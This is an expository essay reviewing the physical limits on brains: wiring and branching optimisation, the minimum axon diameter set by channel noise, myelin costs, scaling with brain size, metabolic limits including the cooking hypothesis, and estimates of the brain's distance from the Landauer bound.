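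Hayward and colleagues propose a different benefit of longer wiring, which is that it lets the synchrony between brain regions vary more over time. Many neuroscientists think this variability helps the brain switch between tasks. Hayward's team simulated each person's brain as 82 oscillators, one per region, which influenced one another after a delay that depended on distance. With the oscillators set to 60 cycles per second, the shorter layouts reduced the variability in 217 of the 280 people, by 20% on average.

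The evidence for this benefit is thin. It comes entirely from simulated oscillators, and no one measured whether the people with more variable dynamics thought better. Hayward and colleagues could adjust the model of each real brain to match a scan, but the rearranged brains don't exist, so there were no scans to match. For these, they chose signal speeds and connection strengths that gave a similar average level of synchrony. Some of the difference in variability may come from those settings rather than from the layout.

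### How much of the grey matter should be wire

Brains can also use material for thicker wires, which carry signals faster. In 2002 Dmitri Chklovskii, Thomas Schikorski and Charles Stevens argued that this explains why axons and dendrites fill about three-fifths of the grey matter.

In a simplified version of the argument, the wires in a piece of tissue have volume W and everything else, such as cell bodies, synapses and blood vessels, has volume N. If all the wires become thicker, signals travel faster, because speed in an axon without myelin is proportional to the square root of its diameter. But the thicker wires also push everything apart, so signals have further to travel.

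The length L of a typical wire grows with the width of the tissue, which is proportional to (N + W)^(1/3). A wire's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its diameter. The diameter is therefore proportional to (W/L)^(1/2), and the speed to (W/L)^(1/4). Dividing length by speed gives

delay ∝ L^(5/4) / W^(1/4) ∝ (N + W)^(5/12) / W^(1/4).

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero shows that the delay is shortest when

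W / (N + W) = (1/4) ÷ (5/12) = 3/5.

Signal delays are shortest at the predicted share of wire, because less wire means thinner, slower wires and more wire means larger tissue for signals to cross. Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens measured the share of wire in samples of grey matter and found it close to the prediction.

The argument is appealing because it predicts a number without adjustable values, but the optimum is very flat. In the formula, halving or doubling the best volume of wire changes its share of the tissue to 43% or 75%, respectively, but lengthens the delay by only about 2.5%. A measured value near the optimum is therefore only modest support for the theory, as with the best firing rate.

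Optimizing for other goals could also lead to a particular share of wire. In an earlier version of the argument, in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Stevens asked what share would allow the most synapses per neuron. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy* proposes another principle, based on the share of grey matter taken up by spines, the small knobs on dendrites that receive most excitatory synapses. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* acknowledges that the full evolutionary cost probably combines volume and delay in some unknown way.

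Tissue that minimises delay does not have the shortest possible wires. Thinner wires would shrink the tissue and shorten every connection, but they would slow the signals. Cajal described this conflict between saving matter and saving time.

### How fibres branch

A neuron that has to reach several targets can save length by sharing part of the route. The shortest network connecting a set of points, called a Steiner tree, usually includes extra branch points between them. *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a set of points whose direct links have a total length of 26.1. Adding branch points cuts the total to 22.0.

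Earlier tests of whether neurons branch in ways that save wiring had mixed results. Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016), in *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*, argue that the branches of inhibitory neurons in the cortex keep the amount of wiring low. *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* instead found that single axons in the cortex are longer than the minimum. The extra length seems to reduce signal delay, although saving material seems to matter more. The estimated balance between the two could change with better data, because the calculation assumed that signals travel at the same speed in every branch, and myelin would make some branches faster.

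Meng and colleagues tested the geometry of branching with much larger maps. If a fibre minimises length, its branch points should follow three rules:

- Each branch point splits one fibre into exactly two.
- The three fibres that meet there lie in one flat plane.
- The angle between each pair of them is 120 degrees.

Neurons break all three rules. In a sample of human cortex, 76% of branch points split a fibre in two, 17% split it in three and the rest split it into more than three. In fruit fly neurons, 92% split in two and 6.5% in three. Meng and colleagues checked that the three-way splits weren't pairs of two-way splits blurred together in the images. Most of the two-way splits weren't flat, and their angles varied widely, with no peak at 120 degrees. Blood vessels, corals, tropical trees and the small flowering plant *Arabidopsis* broke the rules in similar ways.

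Minimising volume doesn't solve the problem. If fibres are simple cylinders, it allows a wider range of angles, but still requires flat, two-way splits.

Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that branching minimises surface area. They treated fibres as tubes with a minimum circumference that join smoothly where they meet. Finding the smallest surface of this kind is mathematically equivalent to a problem physicists had already studied in string theory, which let the researchers calculate the answers.

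When fibres are very thin, the network with the smallest surface follows the same three rules as the network with the shortest length. But as fibres get thicker relative to the distance between their targets, two nearby branch points move together and eventually merge into one three-way split, because a short, thick tube between them would add more surface than it saved.

The theory also predicts that when a side branch's circumference is less than about 0.6 times that of the main fibre, the main fibre should run straight on and the side branch should leave at a right angle. Above that threshold, the main fibre should bend, and bend more as the side branch gets thicker. The measured angles fit this pattern, with thresholds of 0.56 in human neurons and 0.52 in fly neurons. Right-angled side branches made up 18.4% of the human branch points where the main fibre kept about the same thickness,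 and 13.8% of those in the fly.

In the human sample, Meng and colleagues found 4,003 of these sprouts, of which 3,911 (98%) ended in a synapse. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 92%.) They suggest that neurons use the right-angled shape to form spines, which reach nearby axons with little material.

This is a neat explanation, but the 98% is poor evidence for it. Spines receive synapses, so thin sprouts on dendrites will mostly have synapses at their ends, whatever determines the angle. A right angle also takes a spine of a given length as far as possible from its dendrite, which would help it reach axons even if surface area didn't matter. The range of angles and the three-way splits are better evidence, because length minimisation rules out both.

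A neuron plausibly benefits from having less surface area, since a smaller membrane needs less material and less charge for each spike. But corals and trees, which don't spike, follow similar rules, so the pattern may come from something more general about how branching structures grow. The pattern alone isn't enough to show that neurons were shaped by selection for energy-efficient signalling.

A network with small joints also isn't necessarily efficient. The theory takes the targets and the minimum thickness of each fibre as given, so it doesn't test whether a neuron has more targets than it needs or targets that are too far away. Meng and colleagues say that a local optimum need not produce a global one, and that function may matter more at larger scales. Across their six kinds of network, total length averaged 25% more than the Steiner prediction.

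## How small, fast and large neural tissue can get

Meng and colleagues' theory of branching takes the minimum thickness of each fibre as given. Electrical noise accounts for at least part of that minimum in axons.

### The thinnest axon that can carry spikes

Ion channels open and close at random, even in a resting neuron. In a thick axon a stray opening hardly matters, because the charge that enters spreads out along the fibre. A thin axon resists current much more strongly. Its resistance per unit length is inversely proportional to the square of its diameter, so charge builds up near the open channel. In standard cable theory, the voltage change from a small steady current is proportional to

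diameter^(−3/2),

which means that one open channel changes the voltage about 30 times as much in an axon 0.1 micrometres wide as in one 1 micrometre wide. If a sodium channel stays open long enough, the voltage around it reaches the threshold and the neighbouring sodium channels open too. The axon then carries a false spike, which looks like any other to the cells that receive it.

Researchers can't easily record from the thinnest axons, so Faisal and Laughlin simulated them in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (2002). Each square micrometre of the model's membrane had 60 sodium channels and 18 potassium channels, all opening and closing at random. At that density, an axon 0.1 micrometres wide has only about 19 sodium channels per micrometre of length, too few for their random behaviour to average out. In axons thinner than this, a single channel opening could trigger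 a spike, and a millimetre of axon produced more than five false spikes a second. Doubling or halving the number of channels made little difference. The thinnest axons anatomists had found were also about 0.1 micrometres wide.

Faisal and Laughlin published a fuller version of the simulations with John White in 2005. According to the extract in BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, false spikes become significant (more than one every 50 seconds) in somewhat thicker axons, at a diameter of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. Their frequency then rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner.

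In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated how noise affects spikes as they travel along axons. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for cerebellar granule cells, noise produced about one false spike per second. Fewer than 1% of real spikes failed, but their typical timing error grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start of the axon to about 0.6 milliseconds two millimetres further on, and the information per spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

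One false spike a second would be a serious problem in the cortex, where the average neuron may send fewer real ones than that. This simulation used squid channels at 6.3°C, but mammalian axons seem to tolerate being a little thinner. BioNumbers quotes the 2005 paper as giving a critical diameter of 0.15 micrometres for a mammal's pyramidal cell and 0.2 for the squid. False spikes can start anywhere along an axon, and by Lennie's figures the average human cortical cell has 100 millimetres of axon, so a long axon with many branches may need to be well above the minimum diameter. The local axons of pyramidal cells average about 0.3 micrometres.

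This is a material limit because it depends on the properties of ion channels and on the use of spikes. It doesn't seem to depend on fine details. When Faisal and Laughlin changed the number of channels and the current through each one by up to 50%, thin axons either remained noisy or stopped working.

The match with anatomy is less secure than it looked in 2005, because chemical fixation, the usual way of preserving tissue, changes the shape of thin axons. Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, froze mouse brain tissue under high pressure instead. Axons without myelin looked like strings of pearls, with swellings about 0.2 micrometres wide joined by connectors 0.06 micrometres wide. Living axons had the same shape under a high-resolution light microscope, and adding a fixative made them more cylindrical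 within five minutes.

The connectors are thinner than the supposed minimum, but they are less than half a micrometre long. If we treat each swelling and connector as a short cylinder, the whole axon resists current about as much as a uniform tube 0.08 micrometres wide. Faisal and Laughlin estimate that communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. So these axons may be operating at the limit, or beaded axons may have a different limit from the smooth tubes in the simulations. Repeating the simulations with the beaded shape would help settle this.

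For the same reason, cell bodies have a minimum size, which Faisal and Laughlin put at about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres wide produce more than ten false spikes a second. Powering those spikes also appears to take more mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, than very small compartments can hold.

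Axons fill about a third of the cortex, according to Karbowski. Making every axon as thin as possible, by shrinking it from 0.3 to 0.1 micrometres, would reduce axon volume by eight-ninths and free about 30% of the cortex. But signals would travel at less than 60% of their former speed, and noise would corrupt many of them. This suggests that thinner axons alone couldn't make the cortex much more compact.

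### What it costs to send signals faster

In axons without myelin, a spike's speed is proportional to the square root of the axon's diameter. Chklovskii and Stevens relied on this rule in their argument about grey matter. It holds because current flows ahead of the spike inside the axon and spreads a distance proportional to the square root of the diameter, while the time needed to charge each patch of membrane stays about the same whatever the axon's diameter.

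In a myelinated axon, the spike regenerates only at gaps in the myelin. The distance between gaps is proportional to the axon's diameter, and the spike takes about the same time to travel from one gap to the next whatever the diameter, so speed is roughly proportional to diameter. Since the volume of a fibre of fixed length is proportional to the square of its diameter, the same increase in speed requires very different increases in volume in myelinated and unmyelinated axons.

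| Change | Bare axon | Myelinated axon |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter needed to double the speed | 4 times | 2 times |
| Volume, if the length stays the same | 16 times | 4 times |
| Volume, if the length also doubles | 32 times | 8 times |

The last row applies to a brain that doubles in width but keeps the same signal delays. Doubling a bare axon's speed also quadruples its membrane area, so each spike needs about four times as much charge.

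Long, fast connections work much better with myelin. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared species from shrews to whales and found that as brains get larger, white matter shifts from compact, slow, unmyelinated axons towards large, myelinated ones. Similarly, within the human brain, fibres between neighbouring areas of cortex are thinner and have less myelin than long-range fibres, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025). That paper also notes that thick, heavily myelinated fibres use more energy even when they carry no spikes.

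Not all connections are faster in larger brains. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of mice, summarises earlier comparisons in which most axons were about as thin in large brains as in small ones. A small minority were wider in large brains, but not by enough to cancel the extra delay between the hemispheres.

Widening only a minority of fibres makes sense because thicker fibres take up much more space. If 5% of the myelinated fibres in a bundle became four times as thick, they would carry signals four times as fast, and the total fibre volume would grow by 75%. Widening every fibre by the same factor would make the volume 16 times as large. A brain can therefore make room for a few fast fibres to carry urgent signals, as long as most of its signals can travel more slowly.

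Some signals may even benefit from delay. Experiments in cats, monkeys and rabbits have found widely differing delays among axons that link the same two distant regions. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* attributes the thin axons of large brains to lack of space, but suggests that the resulting long delays may also be useful. A range of delays could, for instance, let a circuit compare signals from different moments. If so, making every axon as fast as possible would remove a useful range of delays as well as take up far more room.

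### What changes as a brain grows

White matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) explains this with a geometrical argument. A simplified version assumes that, in every species, each square millimetre of cortex sends out the same number of long fibres and the fibres have the same average thickness. The number of fibres is then proportional to the cortex's surface area. Their average length is proportional to the brain's width, and therefore to the cube root of the grey matter's volume, G.

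If the cortex were equally thick in every species, its area would be proportional to G, and the volume of white matter would be proportional to

G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3).

Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, so its area grows more slowly, roughly as G^0.9. This lowers the predicted exponent from 1.33 to about 1.23. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* (Karbowski, 2003) gives measured exponents from 1.22 to 1.33. With an exponent of 1.23, ten times as much grey matter needs 17 times as much white matter. If the two started out equal, white matter would rise from 50% to 63% of their combined volume.

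In larger brains, each neuron also connects to a smaller share of the others. Synapse density in grey matter is about the same in all mammals, so if every neuron connected to a fixed share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the volume of grey matter. Karbowski estimates that two random cortical neurons are about 170 times less likely to be connected in a human than in a rat. With Lennie's figure of 17,500 synapses per cell and 16 billion cells in the cortex, a human cortical neuron can contact at most about one in a million of the others.

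The figure of 170 assumes that the number of neurons is proportional to the area of the cortex. This is doubtful, because mammalian brains of similar size can contain very different numbers of neurons (Herculano-Houzel, 2011, *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*). The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size.

Connectivity between whole areas of cortex declines less as brains grow. In the maps Karbowski used, the average area connects to about 25% of the others in rats, 27% in cats and 15% in macaques. Karbowski concludes that this share either stays constant as brains grow or falls slowly, depending on how quickly fibres lengthen. The percentages depend heavily on how anatomists divide up the cortex. The estimate for the mouse is 13% with 24 areas and over 70% with eight or fewer.

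Karbowski argues that large brains give up some computing power to save material while keeping their areas connected, and that the exponents may result from this trade-off. In the later review he describes the whole architecture of the cortex as a set of compromises, because improving one feature often makes another worse. This is plausible, but the exponents alone are weak evidence for it, because Zhang and Sejnowski get close to the measured exponent for white matter from a uniform cortex and a compact arrangement of fibres, without assuming anything about how well the brain computes.

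*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* points out that signals on long-distance fibres must also take longer in a larger brain unless the fibres thicken in proportion, which they don't seem to do. A larger brain can respond by doing more of its processing locally. The study of mouse axons raises the possibility that slow communication between the hemispheres favoured their specialisation in different tasks.

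None of this implies that a larger brain would be less capable. A brain twice the size could still run any process that fits into half of it, with the same delays as before. Tasks that need close coordination across the whole brain would get slower, and each added neuron would need more wire than the last. Returns therefore diminish as the brain grows, but the scaling laws don't give a size at which they become negative.

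### How many neurons an animal can feed

How much energy a larger brain needs depends on the kind of animal. Across mammals, brain energy use is proportional to volume to the power of 0.85, according to Karbowski, so a brain with 100 times the volume uses 50 times the energy. Energy use rises more slowly for the body as a whole, which needs about 31 times the energy at 100 times the volume.

Energy use rises faster with brain size in primates. Their brains gain neurons in direct proportion to their mass, and each neuron uses a roughly fixed amount of energy, so a primate brain of twice the size needs twice the energy. The benefit is a large number of neurons, and Herculano-Houzel calculates that the human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have. By this account, the human brain is unusual in size but follows the same rules as other primate brains, a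 view reflected in the title of Herculano-Houzel (2012), *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*.

Gorillas are heavier than humans but have only about 30 billion neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, attribute this to the limited hours available for finding and chewing raw food, which provides few calories. They argue that great apes therefore cannot get enough energy for both a large body and a large number of neurons. In their view, our own genus, *Homo*, probably overcame this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

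A version of the model appears in a critique by Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. Slightly simplified, it says that

hours × calories per hour = 103 × M^0.75 + 6 × 10^-9 × N,

where M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons and energy is in kilocalories a day. (The 2012 model used 70 in place of 103, which Cornélio and colleagues consider too low for an active animal.) The last term gives 516 kilocalories a day for 86 billion neurons, or 25 watts, a little above the usual figure for the human brain.

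In the 2012 model, the calories a primate takes in per hour of feeding increase with body mass to the power of 0.526, more slowly than the calories its body needs. A primate twice as heavy therefore has to eat for about 17% longer each day, not counting the brain's needs. An animal that already spends most of the day eating has little time left to eat the calories that extra neurons would use.

Cornélio and colleagues object that the rule for calories per hour comes from ten species of primates that eat mostly plants, while early humans may have found much richer food. In the equation, a 70-kilogram human with 100 billion neurons needs about 3,100 kilocalories a day. Getting that much takes more than 12 hours at 250 kilocalories an hour, about six hours at 500 and about four at 750. Food quality and foraging skill therefore affect the time needed far more than small changes in body mass or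 neuron number. National Geographic, reporting on the 2012 paper, also noted that the gorilla's leafy diet alone might explain its brain size and that meat and fat could have fed the growing human brain without cooking.

They also calculate that a 110-kilogram gorilla could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same food by losing 10 kilograms. This is a trade-off between body and brain, although they use the example to argue that such a trade-off is unlikely. It favours the brain so strongly that it is hard to see why food alone would have kept gorillas from evolving more neurons.

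The archaeological record is a better argument against cooking as the original cause. *Homo ergaster*, an early human species that appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres, compared with roughly 400 to 500 in most earlier relatives. Cornélio and colleagues find no strong evidence of controlled fire before about 790,000 years ago. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* gives an earlier, often-cited date of 1.5 million years ago, but this would also be too late to explain the start of the expansion. Older fires may have left no trace, and cooking could still have helped the brain to grow later.

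The critique's third line of evidence is an experiment in which adult male mice ate either raw or roasted beef for four days. Cooking didn't increase the energy they got from the meat. This is weak evidence about human evolution, since the test was short, used only lean meat and didn't include starchy plants, which cooking might improve more.

Besides cooking food, people can get more from it by pounding and cutting it with stone tools. *A model for brain life history evolution* suggests that food processing in general could have been enough for substantial brain expansion. So the feeding limit probably constrained the ancestors of humans at some point, but the evidence doesn't show that fire removed it. The limit hardly matters for people with a modern food supply, because another 86 billion neurons would need about 500 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a large sandwich.

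### Whether human brains are near a ceiling

The neuroscientist Michel Hofman has argued from the combined constraints described above that human intelligence is close to its biological limit. Adding neurons makes the brain larger and its connections longer. Speeding up the connections requires thicker axons, which make the brain larger still. Packing the neurons more tightly requires thinner axons, which are slower and, near 0.1 micrometres, too noisy to use.

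These conflicts show that each improvement has drawbacks, but the argument holds only if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. A human brain with twice the volume and the same kind of tissue would need about 20 more watts. It would also be 26% wider, so signals would take about 26% longer to cross it on unchanged fibres. Making the myelinated fibres 26% thicker would cancel the delay, but the extra white matter would make the brain larger again. These drawbacks seem moderate for twice as many neurons, though we can't tell from the physics of axons whether the extra neurons would make much difference to thinking.

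Other species show that brains much larger than ours can work. An elephant's brain weighs 4 to 5 kilograms, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, and Karbowski gives about 10 kilograms for the sperm whale. Neanderthal brains could also be larger than ours. Cornélio and colleagues list volumes of 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for Neanderthals and 1,250 to 1,400 for our own species.

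Elephants and whales are weaker evidence about intelligence, because brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons, as the comparison between primates and rodents shows. Their brains are three to seven times as heavy as those of humans, yet neither is obviously more intelligent. This could be a sign of diminishing returns, and so support a ceiling, but it doesn't show what a human brain of that size could do. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* adds that abilities also depend on how a brain divides into modules and how these connect.

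A brain built like a human one but as heavy as a sperm whale's would have about 600 billion neurons and use about 140 watts. An adult's whole diet supplies only 116 watts, so a primate of human size could hardly have evolved such a brain in the wild. The tissue itself might still work, though the brain would be nearly twice as wide as a human one, which would roughly double the longest signal delays unless its fibres were thicker. Supplying it with blood would be harder, but capillaries fill only 1 to 2% of the cortex in mammals of all sizes, so they don't appear to be short of space. Karbowski regards energy as a soft constraint on the cortex when its blood supply is within a certain range, and as a strong one only outside it.

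Nor have mammals reached the limit on how tightly neurons can be packed, as the brains of parrots and songbirds show.

Several constraints on human brain size have little to do with how well neural tissue works. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which limits the brain's size at birth. The brain then has to grow on what a child can eat, at an age when it uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult's brain does.

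The mother's energy supply may matter even more. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* compares three explanations of how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains. The first is that the animal's own metabolism sets the limit, the second is that a larger brain requires savings in other organs that use a lot of energy, such as the gut, and the third is that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide while her offspring is developing. None works for all mammals, but the review, by Cornélio and colleagues, describes the third as well supported for apes and humans. It also cites a study of 100 mammal species that, after accounting for body fat, found no sign that animals with larger brains have smaller guts or other energy-intensive organs.

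If the mother's energy supply is what limits human brain size, then our brains' present size reflects how much energy ancestral mothers could provide during pregnancy and infant feeding. That size would not be evidence that a larger brain made of the same tissue would think less well.

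## How far the brain is from the thermodynamic minimum

Unlike the limits on axon width, the thermodynamic minimum doesn't depend on what the brain is made of. Comparing the brain with this minimum requires knowing the least heat released per discarded bit and how many bits the brain discards each second. Physicists know the first number precisely, but nobody knows the second.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

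Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a device resets it to 0 whatever it held before. A system's entropy is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the logarithm of the number of states it could be in. The reset reduces the cell's possible states from two to one, so it lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.

Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. The temperature of the surroundings, T, is the energy needed to add one unit of entropy to them. The reset must therefore release heat of at least

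kT ln 2.

The Landauer bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes the bound as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. Riedel also explains that body temperature is the right one to use, even when the air outside the head is cold, because the brain can get rid of entropy only through the blood and skull.

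The bound is lower for a bit whose value is easy to guess. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) uses a general formula for the minimum energy, kT times the fall in entropy. A bit that equals 1 only 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the minimum energy for erasing it is 47% of that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neurons are silent most of the time, so counting one full bit for every moment when a neuron might fire would overestimate the minimum.

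### Computing without erasing

An operation has to release heat only when it merges possible states, so one that keeps them all distinct has no minimum heat output. Moving a bit leaves it with the same two possible values. Copying a bit onto blank memory also keeps the states distinct, because the original and the blank together are either 00 or 10 before the copy and either 00 or 11 after it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proves that such copying can release arbitrarily little heat. However, the copying requires blank memory, and erasing that memory for reuse is subject to the Landauer bound. The heat also approaches zero only as the copying time grows without limit. Real channels may have their own minimums, and Energy Daily reports on recent work to calculate them.

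Ordinary logic does merge states. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A machine that keeps only the output loses information. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this loss in "Logical Reversibility of Computation". A reversible computer keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and then runs backwards, which undoes the record step by step instead of erasing it.

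Riedel points out that a later version of Bennett's method makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower. The machine still has to erase old inputs and answers eventually, but these are usually much smaller than the intermediate results. Building such a machine is a separate problem, and reversible logic saves almost nothing in a device that already releases thousands of kT per operation for other reasons.

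### Dividing 20 watts by the bound

At the thermodynamic minimum, twenty watts is enough power to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. If the brain has 10^14 synaptic events a second, twenty watts works out to 2 × 10^-13 joules per event. If each event also erases one bit, the brain uses about 7 × 10^7 times the minimum energy.

In general,

distance = power ÷ (operations per second × bits per operation × kT ln 2).

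The brain looks ten times closer to the bound if we count ten times as many operations, or ten times as many bits per operation. The table applies the formula to some of the counts used earlier. Its last two rows use Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike in the human cortex.

| Operation counted | Joules per operation | Bits assumed | Multiple of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic event, 10^15 a second | 2 × 10^-14 | 1 | 7 × 10^6 |
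| Synaptic event, 10^14 a second | 2 × 10^-13 | 1 | 7 × 10^7 |
| Synaptic event, 10^14 a second | 2 × 10^-13 | 5 | 1 × 10^7 |
| Spike in a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^-10 | 1 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Spike in a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^-10 | 5 | 1 × 10^10 |

The brain looks much further from the thermodynamic bound when energy is measured per spike than per synaptic event, because one spike produces thousands of synaptic events. Both counts are valid, but a figure for the brain's distance from the bound means little unless it states which was used. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, each event would have to discard about 70 million bits for the brain to reach the bound.

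### Why published estimates disagree

John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts and has 10 billion neurons, which works out to a billionth of a watt per neuron. If each neuron fired ten times a second and each spike counted as one bit, each bit would take about 10^-10 joules, or roughly 3 × 10^10 times the thermodynamic minimum. Modern figures for power and neuron count are higher, but they hardly change such a rough estimate.

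Levy and Calvert's factor of 10^8 is lower mainly because it covers only the energy they assign to computation. Their figures allow a rough check. Their 2020 preprint gave each neuron a little over 7 bits a second, and the published version assigns 0.1 watts to computation. If 16 billion neurons share that power, each bit takes about 9 × 10^-13 joules, or 3 × 10^8 times the bound. Adding the energy for communication would raise the factor to about 10^10, close to the figures for spikes in the table.

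In 2014, Levy and colleagues divided the energy differently and reached a very different conclusion. They assigned nearly all of it to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation comes close to the physical limit. William Levy was first author on both papers, so the change reflects mainly a new view of neural computation rather than new measurements of the brain's energy use.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026, preprint) puts the gap at about six orders of magnitude. It assumes that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 per joule. Landauer's bound allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature, so the gap is a factor of 70,000 to 7 million. Sharma acknowledges that operations and erasures aren't strictly comparable, because one arithmetic operation involves many bits. If each operation discarded 100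 bits, the gap would shrink to a factor of 700 to 70,000.

At the other extreme, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) concludes that the cortex computes at the Landauer limit. Its argument relies on single protons tunnelling through the voltage-sensing part of ion channels. These events are so numerous that the energy per event falls to the limit. But they should count as computation only if the cell's later behaviour depends on the outcome of each one. Otherwise almost any warm object would count as computing near the limit, since its heat also consists of enormous numbers of tiny events.

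### Checking the claim of 79% efficiency

The multiplication behind the most optimistic whole-brain figure is correct. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second at 128 bits each come to 2.37 watts, or 79% of the 3 watts the preprint assigns to computing and communication. Ma and Guo (2026) repeat the claim in the journal version, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*.

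Using the brain's full 20 watts would lower the efficiency to 12%, which would still be remarkable. The number of operations is a much bigger problem. Ma and Guo derive it from an estimate of the brain's storage capacity, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or about 6 × 10^19 bits. They allow 192 bits per operation, for two inputs and one output, and assume that the brain's activity repeats every 50 milliseconds. The number of operations a second is then

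6 × 10^19 ÷ (192 × 0.05) = 6.2 × 10^18.

This in effect assumes that the brain goes through its entire memory 20 times a second, each time erasing two-thirds as many bits as it holds. That is hard to believe, because the brain keeps some memories for decades.

The storage capacity is doubtful too. Ma and Guo count the different moments at which neurons could fire by dividing time into steps of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the Planck time, which they treat as the shortest physically possible step. With steps that short, the timing of one signal within a 20-millisecond window could carry 138 bits. But in Faisal and Laughlin's simulations of thin axons, the typical timing error was about 0.4 milliseconds or more. An error of 0.4 milliseconds leaves about 50 distinguishable moments in the same window, which is less than 6 bits.

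The preprint also includes a conservative estimate of storage, about 900 times smaller, which leaves out an assumed nesting of groups of neurons within larger groups. With that estimate, the same formula puts the brain's energy use at about 1,100 times the minimum, instead of 1.26 times.

A second method in the preprint gives up to 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second. It assumes every neuron fires as fast as its recovery time allows, up to 2,000 times a second. At that rate and Lennie's energy per spike, the cortex alone would need more than 6 kilowatts.

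Ma and Guo's result is close to the Landauer limit, which they take as support for their model of the brain. But an efficiency below 100% shows only that the model is consistent with thermodynamics, and any model with fewer operations would be too.

### What a fair figure has to specify

Most of these problems would be exposed if researchers followed the checklist in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* and reported which energy they counted, how finely they distinguished between states, whether the system has to reset its memory, and how long the process took.

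Some of these choices are easy to make for the brain. It exports little mechanical work and stores little energy, so nearly all of its 20 watts becomes heat, which we can compare directly with the bound. It also reuses its synapses and membranes, so we can't assume it has an endless supply of blank memory.

The choice of baseline matters more. Dividing the information processed during a demanding task by the one extra watt the task uses would make the brain look 20 times as efficient as dividing by the brain's total power use. Both figures could be useful, but the first leaves out the energy used by the resting activity that makes the task possible.

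The answer also depends on which bits researchers count, and that choice can change it by many orders of magnitude. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring learning by the new information about its environment that a system retains. Sharma roughly estimates the brain's memory at 10^15 bytes. If a person filled it in 30 years, the brain would use about 2 × 10^-6 joules per retained bit, or 8 × 10^14 times the bound. Most of that energy goes to seeing, moving and staying alive, so the high figure doesn't mean the brain is a bad learner.

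### A ceiling on the brain's computation

The bound can also limit estimates of how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked several physicists about an argument based on it. A 20-watt brain can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. If each useful operation needs at least one erasure, a computer performing 10^22 arithmetic operations a second should be fast enough to match the brain.

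Riedel was very convinced of the limit on erasures. He also found the conclusion about computers reasonable, provided a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, also accepts 10^22 as a loose upper bound.

The weakest point is the number of operations per erasure, because a reversible brain could perform many operations for each bit it erased. Both physicists think this very unlikely. Riedel argues that useful thinking has to throw information away. For example, trillions of photons bounce off a rock flying towards someone's head, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Kaplan argues from the physics of neurons, which rely on diffusion, a process that always increases entropy, and waste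 energy by making their signals large enough to stand out from noise.

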